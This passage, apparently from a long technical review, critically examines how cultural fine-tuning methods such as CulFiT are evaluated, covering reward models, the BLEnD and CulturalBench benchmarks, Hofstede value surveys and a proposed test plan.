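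One situation is a farewell party at a German workplace, where the norm is to open a gift when you receive it. General reward models preferred a polite answer that advised opening it later in private, while the new model preferred the answer that followed the norm.

To compare reward models, the researchers had each one pick the best of 16 answers. On CultureForest, a test that other researchers built, picking at random gave an average score of 56.9. The new 4B reward model scored 60.2, while all seven general reward models, including one with 70 billion parameters, scored below random choice. The general models did worse when choosing from 16 answers than from 8, so they seem to have preferred less culturally suitable answers.

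Training with the new reward model had mixed results. A weak 7B model improved from 39.9 to 51.8 on CultureForest, but Qwen3-4B gained only 1.4 points and Qwen3-8B gained nothing. The gains were more consistent on the researchers' own test, but the GPT model that graded that test had also supplied the training scores.

Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0 after training with a general reward model. A drop this large may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. The researchers attribute a small drop with their own method to the same problem.

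Written norms also present one custom as valid for everyone. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) instead balances the preferences of different communities when training a reward model. This improved the reward model for minority groups by up to 7 points in tests covering seven countries.

### When a few hundred native ratings are worth more

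The value of a rating depends on how often the judge is right. If a judge chooses correctly between two answers with probability $p$ and its errors are random, $n$ of its choices carry roughly as much information as $n(2p-1)^2$ perfect ones. If native speakers are right 90 percent of the time, 300 of their choices are equivalent to about 190 perfect ones. To match them, a judge that is right 60 percent of the time would need 4,800 choices, and one that is right 86 percent of the time would need about 370.

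Native speakers' ratings are most valuable for unwritten norms, associations and missing context, where model judges do badly and native speakers know the answers. They are also more valuable for communities that the model judge knows little about. For written norms or facts in a reliable source, a model judge given the text is nearly as good and much cheaper.

The calculation understates the value of native ratings when a judge's errors are systematic. If a judge always scores the polite answer higher, thousands more of its ratings will repeat the same error. A small group of students can also share a bias, so 300 ratings from 30 people of different ages and regions are better than 300 from two people.

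Even a modest number of ratings can help. Guo and colleagues found that a quarter of their Chinese training data, or about 380 pairs, improved models of several sizes. Annotators rated nine answers to each question, so those pairs required about 3,400 ratings. At a minute per rating and the Chinese annotators' wage of $18 an hour, that would cost about $1,000.

A pilot can show whether native ratings are worth paying for. In each language, three native speakers and the automatic judge could rate the same 100 answers. If the speakers agree with each other but not with the judge, the project needs native ratings or written norms. If the speakers disagree with each other, the project probably shouldn't train the model toward a single preferred answer.

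After the pilot, it makes sense to have several LLM judges rate the rest and send the answers they disagree on to native speakers. There will probably be many of these, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports especially weak agreement between judges on cultural sensitivity. People should also rate some answers that all the judges agree on, because the judges may all make the same mistake.

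## Testing whether cultural knowledge improved

CulFiT raised both target models' scores on all four tests of cultural knowledge that Feng and colleagues used, but two of the tests resemble the training data too closely to provide strong evidence. CulturalBench and BLEnD provide better evidence because people wrote their questions. Scores rose by 4 to 7 points on CulturalBench and by about 3 on BLEnD. These figures come from CulFiT's developers, and no other team seems to have published a test of it.

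### What the four tests ask

The developers made the GlobalCultureQA test by the same procedure as the training data. It has 1,104 open-ended questions on 400 topics in 23 languages, and answers receive a cultural F1 score. In the proceedings abstract, Feng and colleagues call the test GlobalOpinionQA, which is also the name of an older set of survey questions by other researchers.

CANDLE500 has 500 multiple-choice questions with two to five options each. Nguyen and colleagues took the questions from quiz websites rather than making them from the statements in CANDLE. They wanted to find out whether those statements would help GPT-3 answer the questions.

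Feng and colleagues used the easier version of CulturalBench, with 1,224 questions in which the model picks one of four options. Scores are much lower on the hard version, where the model must judge all four options correctly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.9 percent on the easier version in Feng's tests and 34.75 percent on the hard version in tests by Zeng and colleagues. If its errors were independent, a model that judges each option correctly 77 percent of the time would get all four right only about 35 percent of the time.

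*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of everyday life in 16 countries and regions. The researchers asked at least two native speakers per region for questions on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat. They removed questions that fit only one country, which left 500 they could ask about every region. Five people from each region answered each question about their own region, and a model's answer counts as correct if any of the five gave it.

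On average, 3.16 of the five people gave the most common answer, which means many questions have several correct answers. Another local person would probably not score 100 percent either.

BLEnD also has multiple-choice questions, which Zeng and colleagues used. Feng and colleagues used the short-answer questions in the local language, which are much harder.

### The scores

The table shows the published scores, with BLEnD averaged over the 16 regions. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two models.

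| Test | Llama 3.1 | with CulFiT | Qwen2.5 | with CulFiT | GPT-4o | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalCultureQA (F1) | 64.5 | 72.9 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 72.8 | about 2 |
| CANDLE500 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 5 |
| CulturalBench | 66.5 | 73.1 | 68.9 | 72.9 | 84.1 | 4 |
| BLEnD | 44.6 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 62.2 | 1.4 |

These margins are probably a little too wide because they are calculated as if the two models' results were independent, although both models answered the same questions. The first margin is also based on an assumed standard deviation of 25 points for the F1 scores of single answers. None of the margins includes the variation between training runs, which could be as large.

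Llama's gains are clearly larger than the margins of error on every test. Qwen's 18-question gain on CANDLE500 could be due to chance. Its 49-question gain on CulturalBench is just large enough to be convincing.

The BLEnD results by region show where the gains came from:

| Region | Llama 3.1 | Change with CulFiT | Qwen2.5 | Change with CulFiT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.5 | +3.0 | 78.5 | +1.6 | 84.3 |
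| United Kingdom | 76.5 | +6.8 | 72.5 | +5.0 | 82.4 |
| Mexico | 64.1 | +2.1 | 58.2 | +2.1 | 76.4 |
| Spain | 61.6 | +6.0 | 64.6 | +2.2 | 78.5 |
| Indonesia | 58.8 | +6.1 | 49.6 | +9.4 | 69.5 |
| China | 56.5 | +0.8 | 60.3 | +3.0 | 76.5 |
| South Korea | 50.9 | −1.8 | 52.2 | +4.2 | 66.4 |
| Iran | 48.5 | +1.3 | 36.2 | +3.0 | 70.6 |
| Greece | 41.5 | +0.7 | 21.1 | +9.1 | 65.3 |
| Algeria | 40.7 | +5.0 | 38.2 | −1.3 | 60.4 |
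| Azerbaijan | 39.9 | +4.1 | 38.6 | +2.6 | 59.5 |
| North Korea | 36.3 | +1.4 | 25.7 | +5.0 | 46.0 |
| Northern Nigeria | 20.4 | +0.6 | 24.6 | +1.1 | 40.3 |
| Assam (India) | 15.1 | +6.7 | 19.3 | +1.2 | 43.7 |
| West Java (Indonesia) | 12.4 | +7.7 | 21.2 | +3.0 | 55.8 |
| Ethiopia | 8.3 | +4.1 | 11.4 | +0.2 | 20.5 |

With 500 questions per region, the margin of error for a change in one region's score is about 4 to 6 points. Llama's gain in Sundanese, the language of West Java, is well outside its margin (12.43 to 20.13). Its gain in Amharic, the language used for Ethiopia, is barely outside its margin (8.26 to 12.34). Llama's loss in South Korea and Qwen's in Algeria are small enough to be due to chance. The most convincing result is that each model improved in 15 of the 16 regions.

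Only Llama improved more in languages with little online text than in other languages, although Feng and colleagues highlight the gains in those languages. Llama gained an average of 4.6 points in Sundanese, Amharic, Assamese, Azerbaijani and Hausa, and 2.9 in the others. Qwen gained 1.6 in those five languages and 3.9 in the others. The training also did little to even out the models' knowledge of different countries. Llama's score for the United States was 74 points above its score for Ethiopia before training and 73 points above afterwards.

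### Two tests that favour the trained model

The 8B Llama model trained with CulFiT matches GPT-4o on GlobalCultureQA but trails it by 10 to 14 points on the other three tests. If the model had reached GPT-4o's level overall, those gaps should have closed too, so it more likely learned to write the kind of answer that the generator model writes.

Training improved precision more than recall in both models. Llama's precision rose from 62.5 to 74.7, while its recall rose only from 69.0 to 71.2. Qwen's precision rose from 67.0 to 72.2, but its recall fell from 68.8 to 67.6, meaning it covered slightly less of the reference answers than before. Recall is the better measure of knowledge here, since precision can rise simply because a model stops mentioning things that the reference leaves out. The loose matching behind cultural F1 makes small differences even less certain.

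Some published F1 scores don't match their precision and recall. Untrained Llama's score is about a point too low, and the mismatch also affects Mistral and Aya, two of the models used for comparison. Recomputing every F1 score from precision and recall gives 69.8 for the trained Qwen model and 69.7 for Aya, which had no CulFiT training.

CANDLE500 is less compromised than GlobalCultureQA because its questions come from outside the procedure, but its content overlaps with the training data. When Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3 each CANDLE500 question along with the two most similar CANDLE statements, its score rose from 77.0 to 81.4 percent. Statements that GPT-3 had written itself lowered the score to 75.4 percent. Some of the answers are therefore in CANDLE, which is one of the two sources of CulFiT's SFT data.

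The overlap may not explain all of Llama's gain. Training added 8.8 points, twice what GPT-3 gained from having the relevant statements in its prompt. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the two statements given for each question may have missed some answers that the full collection contains.

Answering quiz questions with facts learned from CANDLE is a real but narrow improvement. It doesn't show that the model would do better on customs the collection leaves out. The same problem occurs in other kinds of training. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

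Anyone repeating the work could also include the test questions in the training data by accident, because the Candle website offers the 500 questions for download on the same page as the statements. Nothing suggests that this happened with CulFiT.

### How far the human-written tests can be trusted

CulturalBench and BLEnD differ from CulFiT's training data in both format and origin. The model was trained to write paragraphs, but these tests require choosing an option or giving a short answer, such as the name of a snack. Imitating the generator model's style would hardly help with such questions, so gains on these tests are better evidence of knowledge than gains on GlobalCultureQA.

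The gains still have several possible causes. The first is training in general, which Feng and colleagues can't rule out because they have no version trained on the same amount of non-cultural data. In the Korean experiment by Yoo and colleagues, training on general questions translated into Korean produced 2.6 of the 4.9 points that the full method gained on CulturalBench. If the same share applied to CulFiT, only about 2 to 3 points of its CulturalBench gains would come from cultural material.

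Better language skills could also explain the gains on BLEnD. A correct answer about what people in West Java eat for breakfast gets no credit if it is in Indonesian or misspells the Sundanese word. Training on translated data might fix such problems without adding any cultural knowledge. BLEnD includes the same 500 questions about West Java in English, so testing the models on both versions would separate the two effects. Myung and colleagues found that models did better in English than in the local language for cultures whose languages have few resources, which makes better language skills a plausible explanation for the gains in Sundanese and Amharic.

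Choosing the DPO threshold on CulturalBench may also have slightly inflated the gain on that benchmark. For BLEnD, Feng and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the answers vary between runs. Repeating the test would show how much the regional scores vary.

The GPT-4o mini row of the BLEnD table looks wrong. It lists 69.7 for West Java, 14 points above the larger GPT-4o, and 53.6 for South Korea, 13 points below it. The two figures are probably swapped. This doesn't affect CulFiT's scores, but it is a reason to check the rest of the table.

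The choice of target model mattered about as much as the training. Untrained Aya and untrained Llama had the same average over all 16 regions, but untrained Aya beat the trained Llama model by 2 to 5 points in Algeria, Greece, South Korea and Indonesia. A team interested in one country should therefore test several models before training any.

### The human study

Feng and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to 100 randomly chosen questions without knowing which model had written them. The trained Llama model won on 38 questions against the untrained one, tied on 46 and lost on 16. Against GPT-4o, it won on 26, tied on 50 and lost on 24.

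The first result is unlikely to be luck. If the two models were equally good, a split of 38 to 16 or more lopsided would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The second result does not favor either model.

But the raters were four postgraduate students, all proficient in Chinese and English, and the test covers the whole world. They judged readability, relevance and cultural awareness. They could judge readability, but they would rarely know which of two answers about an Ethiopian wedding was true. Raters in that position may prefer a confident answer to an honest one that includes a caveat, such as the untrained model's answer about kin selection in France.

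Agreement among the raters was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. That is high for such judgments, but four people with similar backgrounds can agree on an answer that a local reader would reject. The study provides decent evidence that CulFiT makes answers more appealing to readers outside the culture, but little evidence of whether the answers are accurate.

### No independent test so far

Other researchers know about CulFiT but haven't tested it. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) cite it in *CultureMINE*, a survey of more than 375 papers on the cultural abilities of language technology, but they did not rerun its experiments. Zeng and colleagues also cite CulFiT but leave it out of their comparison of training data. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their work on CultureManager, although they tested on CulturalBench and used the same two models as CulFiT, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

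The methods can't be compared using published scores. Zhang and colleagues used the hard version of CulturalBench, as did *CAReDiO* (2025), which presents a rival way of choosing training data, but Feng and colleagues report only the easier version. Their code is public, so running the hard version would be an easy first step.

The original comparison has the same weakness. Its only other culture-trained model, based on CultureBank, scored 38.4 percent on CANDLE500 and 53.8 percent on CulturalBench, far below every model without cultural training. But in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, CultureBank data improved a newer model on all four of their tests. The low scores in the original comparison therefore probably reflect an older base model, and they don't show that CulFiT's data is better than CultureBank's.

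An independent test is worth having because culture training can even lower BLEnD scores, as it did for Sahu and colleagues.

### How current models compare

GPT-4o was a natural model to compare against when Feng and colleagues did their work, but it dates from 2024. There don't seem to be published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on CulturalBench or the short-answer version of BLEnD, so we can't say exactly how far ahead of CulFiT they are.

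The closest match is a competition on new BLEnD questions. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 17 more pairs of language and culture, including Irish, Basque and Moroccan Arabic. The main results use the new data because some models may have trained on the original questions, public since 2024. Such prior exposure matters less for CulFiT's gains, since any advantage from it would already have raised the models' scores before CulFiT training.

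With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 percent on the new short-answer questions, the same as the best team, and a Qwen3 model averaged 52. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 31 percent in Moroccan Arabic to 85 percent for Singapore in English. One team beat it by 14 points in Irish and in Singaporean Tamil, so better methods can help in smaller languages. But neither GPT-4.1 nor the Qwen3 model is a leading model any more.

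Newer models have been evaluated on tests that combine text with images. On *PUMA* (2026), a test of Polish culture, Claude Fable 5 averaged 78.0 across six categories, compared with 61.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 52.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test about cuisines, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored highest, at 57.1 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its wrong answers were no more likely than chance to name a cuisine from the same cultural family as the correct one, so it was not just confusing related cuisines.

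These tests can't be compared directly with CulFiT's, but the differences between models are much bigger than its gains of 3 to 9 points. On the INCLUDE-2.0 questions that need local knowledge, Gemini 3.5 Flash was about 46 points ahead of Llama 3.1-8B in the original languages.

### A minimal test plan

A better test of CulFiT, or of any similar method, could be fairly small. If the trained and untrained models differ in correctness on a quarter of the questions, about 780 questions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 5 percentage points. Ten countries with 80 questions each would be enough for an overall result, but not for claims about any one country.

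1. Before generating any training data, set aside some of the sources: whole websites, and a few topics for every country. Splitting the finished questions at random isn't enough, because the same fact could end up in both halves.
2. Recruit at least two people from each country to write questions about everyday life. They should have lived there for at least half their lives, the rule that Ousidhoum and colleagues used for the people who answered their new questions, and they should work without search engines or language models. Have others from the country check that each question has a clear set of acceptable answers.
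3. Write every question in both English and the local language. Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues (2026) had native annotators do this for a test called Macaron, using 100 templates so that the questions matched across languages. A gain in only one language suggests better access to facts the model already had, or better command of that language.
4. Search the training data for the fact behind each question, and report the scores separately for facts that occur there and facts that don't. The first score shows whether the model learned the material, and the second whether the training helped beyond it.
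5. Compare the trained model with the untrained one, with the untrained one given a good prompt, and with versions trained on equal amounts of general data and of a rival method's data. Train each version at least three times.
6. For about 20 open questions per country, ask three local people to mark false or odd statements in each model's answer without knowing which model wrote it. Let them choose "I don't know", and count errors separately from readability.
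7. Keep the questions private until all the models have been tested, and write new ones for the next round.

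## Testing whether the model's values moved closer to people's

Feng and colleagues also report that CulFiT brought their models' survey answers closer to those of people in nine cultures. But the trained models were still further from these cultures than a model that scored 50 out of 100 on everything would be. The paper doesn't fully specify the scoring, so it's hard to tell whether the models' values improved at all.

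### How the test works

The test uses a framework by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who compared national cultures using surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. The framework now has six dimensions. The table's descriptions of them roughly follow Gerlach and Eriksson's *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021), and Hofstede's scores for two countries are taken from *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026).

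| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | Saudi Arabia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People expect and accept unequal power | 95 | 40 |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | 25 | 91 |
| Masculinity | Society prefers achievement and material rewards | 60 | 62 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People dislike ambiguous situations | 80 | 46 |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education | 36 | 26 |
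| Indulgence | Society lets people enjoy life freely | 52 | 68 |

The current questionnaire has 24 questions, four for each dimension. Feng and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions and told the model to represent the people of a given culture. The nine cultures were Arabic, Argentine, Bangladeshi, Brazilian, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese and Turkish.

The formula for power distance is

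$$\text{PDI} = 35(\mu_7 - \mu_2) + 25(\mu_{20} - \mu_{23}) + C,$$

where $\mu_7$ is the average answer to question 7 and $C$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. As Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) words them, questions 7 and 2 ask how important it is to be consulted by your boss and to have a boss you can respect, from 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (little or none). Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Question 23 asks whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

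Suppose a model playing a South Korean answers 3 to question 7, 2 to question 2, 4 to question 20 and 3 to question 23. If the constant is zero, its score is 35 × (3 − 2) + 25 × (4 − 3) = 60, which is also South Korea's published score. If it had answered 2 to question 7 (being consulted is "very important") instead of 3 ("of moderate importance"), its score would have been 25.

Feng and colleagues then compute the distance between the model's six scores and the national ones:

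$$\text{Distance} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6} \left(s_d^{\text{model}} - s_d^{\text{people}}\right)^2}.$$

Averaged over the nine cultures, CulFiT reduced this distance from 174.83 to 135.24 for Llama 3.1 and from 157.41 to 140.32 for Qwen2.5. Dividing by $\sqrt{6}$ gives the typical gap on a single dimension, which fell from 71 to 55 points for Llama and from 64 to 57 for Qwen. Both trained models also had smaller distances than GPT-4o.

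### A model that always scores 50

Gaps of 55 points are very large on scales meant to run from 0 to 100. By the same formula, Hofstede's scores for Saudi Arabia and the United States are only 94 apart. So when the trained models played a culture, their scores were on average further from that culture's than those two countries' are from each other.

A model that scored 50 on every dimension would know nothing about any country, yet it would be only 62 from Saudi Arabia and 53 from the United States. For three of CulFiT's nine cultures, AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World* gives scores on the first four dimensions:

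| Country | Power distance | Uncertainty avoidance | Individualism | Masculinity | Distance from 50 on these four | Largest possible distance on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 60 | 85 | 18 | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| Argentina | 49 | 86 | 46 | 56 | 37 | 80 |
| Brazil | 69 | 76 | 38 | 49 | 34 | 79 |

The last column assumes that the two missing scores are as far from 50 as the scale allows. No country with scores between 0 and 100 can be more than $50\sqrt{6}$, or about 122, from the all-50 profile. Both trained models had average distances above that, which is possible because a model's own scores can fall far outside that range. Power distance, for example, can be anything from −240 to 240 before the researcher adds the constant.

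A model can reduce its distance to most countries just by giving less extreme answers. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer the survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. Whichever country the models played, their average scores were near the middle of almost every scale. By distance alone, India looked like the best match, but mainly because its real scores are close to the international average.

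The researchers therefore divide a country's distance from the international average by the models' distance from the country. If both distances are measured in the same way, a model that gave the average profile for every country would get a ratio of 1. The ten models together scored above 1 for only five of the 20 countries: the United States (1.99), Germany (1.13), Japan, India and Spain. They scored below 1 for the other five countries that are also in CulFiT's test, and the lowest of these ratios was for Bangladesh (0.59).

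Feng and colleagues report only averages over the nine cultures, so their gains could come from the same kind of shift towards the middle. They could check this by testing whether the model's Korean profile is closer to South Korea's scores than to Brazil's. A model can easily fail this test, since adapters trained for one culture often do no better on that culture than other adapters.

### The missing constants

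The distances also depend on the six constants, which the CulFiT paper doesn't specify. It says only that constants can move the scores into the range from 0 to 100 or match new data to Hofstede's old data.

The constants may have been zero. A model that gave the same answer to all 24 questions would then score 0 on every dimension, a distance of 154 from Saudi Arabia's scores and 145 from those of the United States. CulFiT's averages are in a similar range. Other papers have set the constants to zero, including *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023). This is harmless when a paper compares a model's profiles only with each other, but it distorts any comparison with national scores.

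The choice of constant can even decide whether training appears to help. Suppose a country's score is 60, and training raises a model's score before the constant from 0 to 20:

| Constant | Gap before training | Gap after training | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | Better |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | No change |
| 60 | 0 | 20 | Worse |

The published formula for masculinity may contain another error. Feng and colleagues give its second weight as 25, while *Calibrated to Whom?* gives it as 35, citing the survey's manual. If Feng and colleagues also used 25 in their calculations, this changes the score by 10 points for each point of difference between the two answers that the weight applies to.

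Comparing differences between countries solves the problem of the constants, because they cancel out. Hofstede's power distance score is 55 points higher for Saudi Arabia than for the United States, so a model that imitates people from both countries well should show a similar difference. *Calibrated to Whom?* uses such differences throughout. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) instead checks whether a model ranks cultures in the right order. Feng and colleagues could use either method with the answers they already have.

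### Whether the survey works on people

Hofstede meant the survey for comparing societies, not for measuring how far one group is from a published score. Its official web page, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module*, restricts it to comparing samples from two or more societies that match in everything but culture. Hofstede explained why in a 2013 article, *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, which responded to two researchers who had surveyed 329 students from seven Arab societies and were surprised that their scores differed from his. He replied that they were comparing students with IBM employees, and that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but can't be expected to reproduce the scores.

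When one model plays nine nationalities, the samples are arguably very well matched, since only the nationality changes. This is another reason to compare differences.

The current questionnaire doesn't seem to measure what it should, even when people answer it. Gerlach and Eriksson gave half of it to 22,863 people in 57 countries. The resulting national scores correlated with the published ones at only 0.17 for power distance, 0.23 for individualism and 0.28 for indulgence. Questions that should measure the same dimension also didn't vary together across countries. Most participants were students, but on a separate measure of how much people value autonomy, the samples agreed fairly well with the World Values Survey (0.65), so the choice of participants is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor results.

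So a model that imitated today's Koreans perfectly could still do badly on CulFiT's test. Feng and colleagues have no human group for comparison, so their results don't show how small a distance is realistic.

The national scores are uncertain too. *Calibrated to Whom?* includes a second Saudi profile, from a 2021 study, with a power distance of 72 instead of 95 and an indulgence score of 14 instead of 52. The two Saudi profiles are 56 apart over all six dimensions, which is more than CulFiT's improvement for either model. The Culture Factor, a company that publishes national scores online, revised its scores for individualism and long-term orientation in October 2023, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Anyone repeating the test therefore needs to know which version Feng and colleagues used.

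Despite these faults, parts of the framework are still useful. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, Minkov (2017) tested it with nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries and found that individualism holds up well with improved questions. A test of language models could start with that dimension and use the newer questions.

### How stable a model's answers are

A model's answers to survey questions can change for reasons unrelated to values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four options each. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries.

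They also found that leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. When GPT-4o had to choose whether to save lives in one country or another, it seemed to value some nationalities more. When it could answer "no preference", it always did.

CulFiT's test is especially sensitive to such shifts. Feng and colleagues use the model's most likely answer to each multiple-choice question, so each profile is probably calculated from 24 single answers. Changing one answer by one step moves a dimension's score by 25 to 40 points. Llama's typical gap shrank by 16 points, which is less than the scores would move if one answer per dimension changed by one step.

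Random shifts tend to cancel out over nine cultures and 216 answers, so Llama's improvement is more believable than Qwen's, which is less than half as large. But if training changes a general habit, such as preferring the first option, that effect won't cancel out. Repeating the survey in both option orders and five wordings would take 2,160 short answers per model, which requires very little compute.

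Khan and colleagues also tried to make the models answer like people from 15 countries. With an ordinary role-playing prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between different countries' answers. Optimising the prompt with examples of human answers reduced this to about twice the gap between countries.

These ratios exaggerate the failure somewhat, because the models gave a single answer to each question while the national figures presumably summarise many people. An individual Korean would also differ from the Korean average on many questions, perhaps by more than the Japanese average does. Khan and colleagues caution that their results don't make such surveys fundamentally invalid. All five models are also now old.

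### Playing a country on request

CulFiT's survey prompt names a culture and tells the model to consider nothing else. Most users never write such a prompt, so the test measures how well the model can play a Turkish person rather than how it advises a Turkish user. Training could improve the role-play without changing the advice.

Testing role-play is reasonable, since a model used all over the world arguably has no single correct set of default values. A company in Turkey can name the country in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and a model that responds well to this is useful. But this supports a narrower claim than Feng and colleagues' phrase "better cultural value alignment".

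To test how the model ordinarily behaves, researchers could ask it the survey questions without assigning it a role, and also give it practical problems in which the same values matter. To test power distance, for example, they could ask it in Turkish how to tell a manager that a plan won't work, then have local people judge the advice.

### Averages and stereotypes

A national average doesn't show whether people agree or are split. If half of a country answers 1 and half answers 5, the average is 3, the same as in a country where everybody answers 3. A model that matched the average exactly could therefore be wrong about nearly everyone in the first country.

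Training on a single answer per country hides disagreement within that country, and the model may then apply the majority view to a user who gave no sign of sharing it.

The main reply is that ignoring national differences also does harm, because models then default to the habits of English-speaking countries. This is a good reason to teach a model about those differences, but it can learn them as proportions of people who hold each view. A test can also compare the whole spread of answers instead of the average.

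### Training on simulated conversations

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) use such a test but train on different material from CultureLLM. CultureLLM trains a model on survey answers, so testing it on similar questions partly measures memory. Liu and colleagues wanted to see whether a model could learn values from watching people interact, as children do. Their method, CLCA, covers China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom.

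1. GPT-4 adapts social situations to each culture, for example by moving a scene from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou.
2. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B play the people in the scene, each with a private goal.
3. GPT-4 rates the conversations, and the researchers discard the poor ones. This left 509 conversations.
4. A model writes down the intention behind each turn and whether it reflects a cultural expectation.
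5. A smaller model learns both to continue the conversations and to state the intentions, using a LoRA adapter.

The test consists of 44 questions on social values from the World Values Survey. For each culture, the model answers as 1,000 different people, using the age, sex and other details of real respondents. The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P_i(k)\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)},$$

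where $M$ is the number of questions, $P_i(k)$ is the share of the model's simulated people who choose answer $k$ to question $i$, and $Q_i(k)$ is the share of real people who do. It is 0 if the two match exactly. If people split 60 to 40 and all the simulated people choose the majority answer, it is 0.51 with natural logarithms.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with different training data. The last column gives the share of the model's answers that matched those of the real person it was playing.

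| Training data | Divergence | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Conversations and intentions (CLCA) | 0.511 | 39.7% |
| Conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Conversations about mathematics problems | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Factual conversations based on Wikipedia | 0.601 | 32.4% |
| Role-play about cultural facts | 0.613 | 31.5% |

CLCA clearly helped this model. The improvement in matching answers is reassuring because a model could get the overall proportions right while assigning opinions to the wrong people. The model also improved when the questions were in the local languages, although all its training conversations were in English. But its final divergence of 0.511 is still about as bad as giving everybody the majority answer on a 60–40 question.

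The results for six other models were weaker. Two small Qwen models improved by about 0.043 each, and Llama 3.2 3B improved by 0.024. Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B improved by less than the 0.019 that Llama 3.1 8B gained from training on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B became slightly worse, but its values before the training (0.482) were already closer to people's than Llama 3.1 8B's were afterward.

The last two rows of the table raise a doubt about CulFiT, which trains mostly on cultural facts. In this experiment, training on facts about a culture did not bring the model's values closer to those of its people. This doesn't contradict CulFiT's result, because the factual sets were small, with only 200 conversations in the Wikipedia one, while CulFiT uses tens of thousands of examples. But training on mathematics moved the survey answers more than either factual set did, which suggests that part of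 CulFiT's change could also come from fine-tuning in general.

CLCA relies partly on survey data. The prompts for the role-playing models included information from Hofstede's dimensions and from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries according to their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. Some of the test's content therefore probably reached the training data through these national averages.

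Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations can also contain stereotypes. In one, a security guard in a Chinese shopping mall offers to escort a tourist to the toilet. The intention label attributes the offer to the respect that Chinese culture requires towards an older person. But the tourist is 45 and the guard is 35, and a helpful guard in any country might make the same offer.

People from each culture reviewed the intentions in a small sample of conversations. They accepted 87 percent of all the intentions but only 79 percent of those labelled as cultural. For Germany, they accepted 61 percent of the cultural ones. Two reviewers sometimes gave the same material opposite ratings, so one reviewer per country wouldn't be enough.

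### Effects on safety

Training a model on people's values could also lead it to treat their opinions as facts, a risk that training on recipes or holidays mostly avoids. For example, CultureLLM uses the survey statement that men make better political leaders. A model that answers "Strongly agree" when asked how people in Jordan responded is reporting a survey result. But if it also starts to treat the statement as true, it may give a Jordanian woman worse advice about standing for election.

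*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data in several languages can affect a model's safety, and that the effects are uneven. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether CulFiT changed their models' responses to harmful requests.

Such a test needs little new material. Researchers could give the original and trained models the same harmful requests in each training language, with and without a prompt that names a culture. They could also ask both models for career, legal and family advice in pairs of messages that differ only in the user's sex or religion. If the trained model gives worse advice to one user in a pair and the original doesn't, the training has done harm, even if the model's survey scores have moved closer to the national average.

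## Testing whether general reasoning survived

Culture training could cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Feng and colleagues found no sign of it in their two CulFiT models, and most other culture researchers who checked found little or none. The main exception is an experiment by Adilazuarda and colleagues, in which training on cultural norms cut a model's exam score by more than half. Most of that drop seems to come from the form of the answers rather than lost knowledge, but none of these teams tested widely enough to rule out forgetting.

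### The favourable results

Feng and colleagues used three multiple-choice tests. CommonsenseQA covers everyday situations, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible next sentence in a short description, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error for the change, assuming the researchers used the full public question sets (1,221, 10,042 and 12,032 questions).

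| Model | Test | Before CulFiT | After CulFiT | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | CommonsenseQA | 70.1 | 73.1 | +3.0 | 3.6 |
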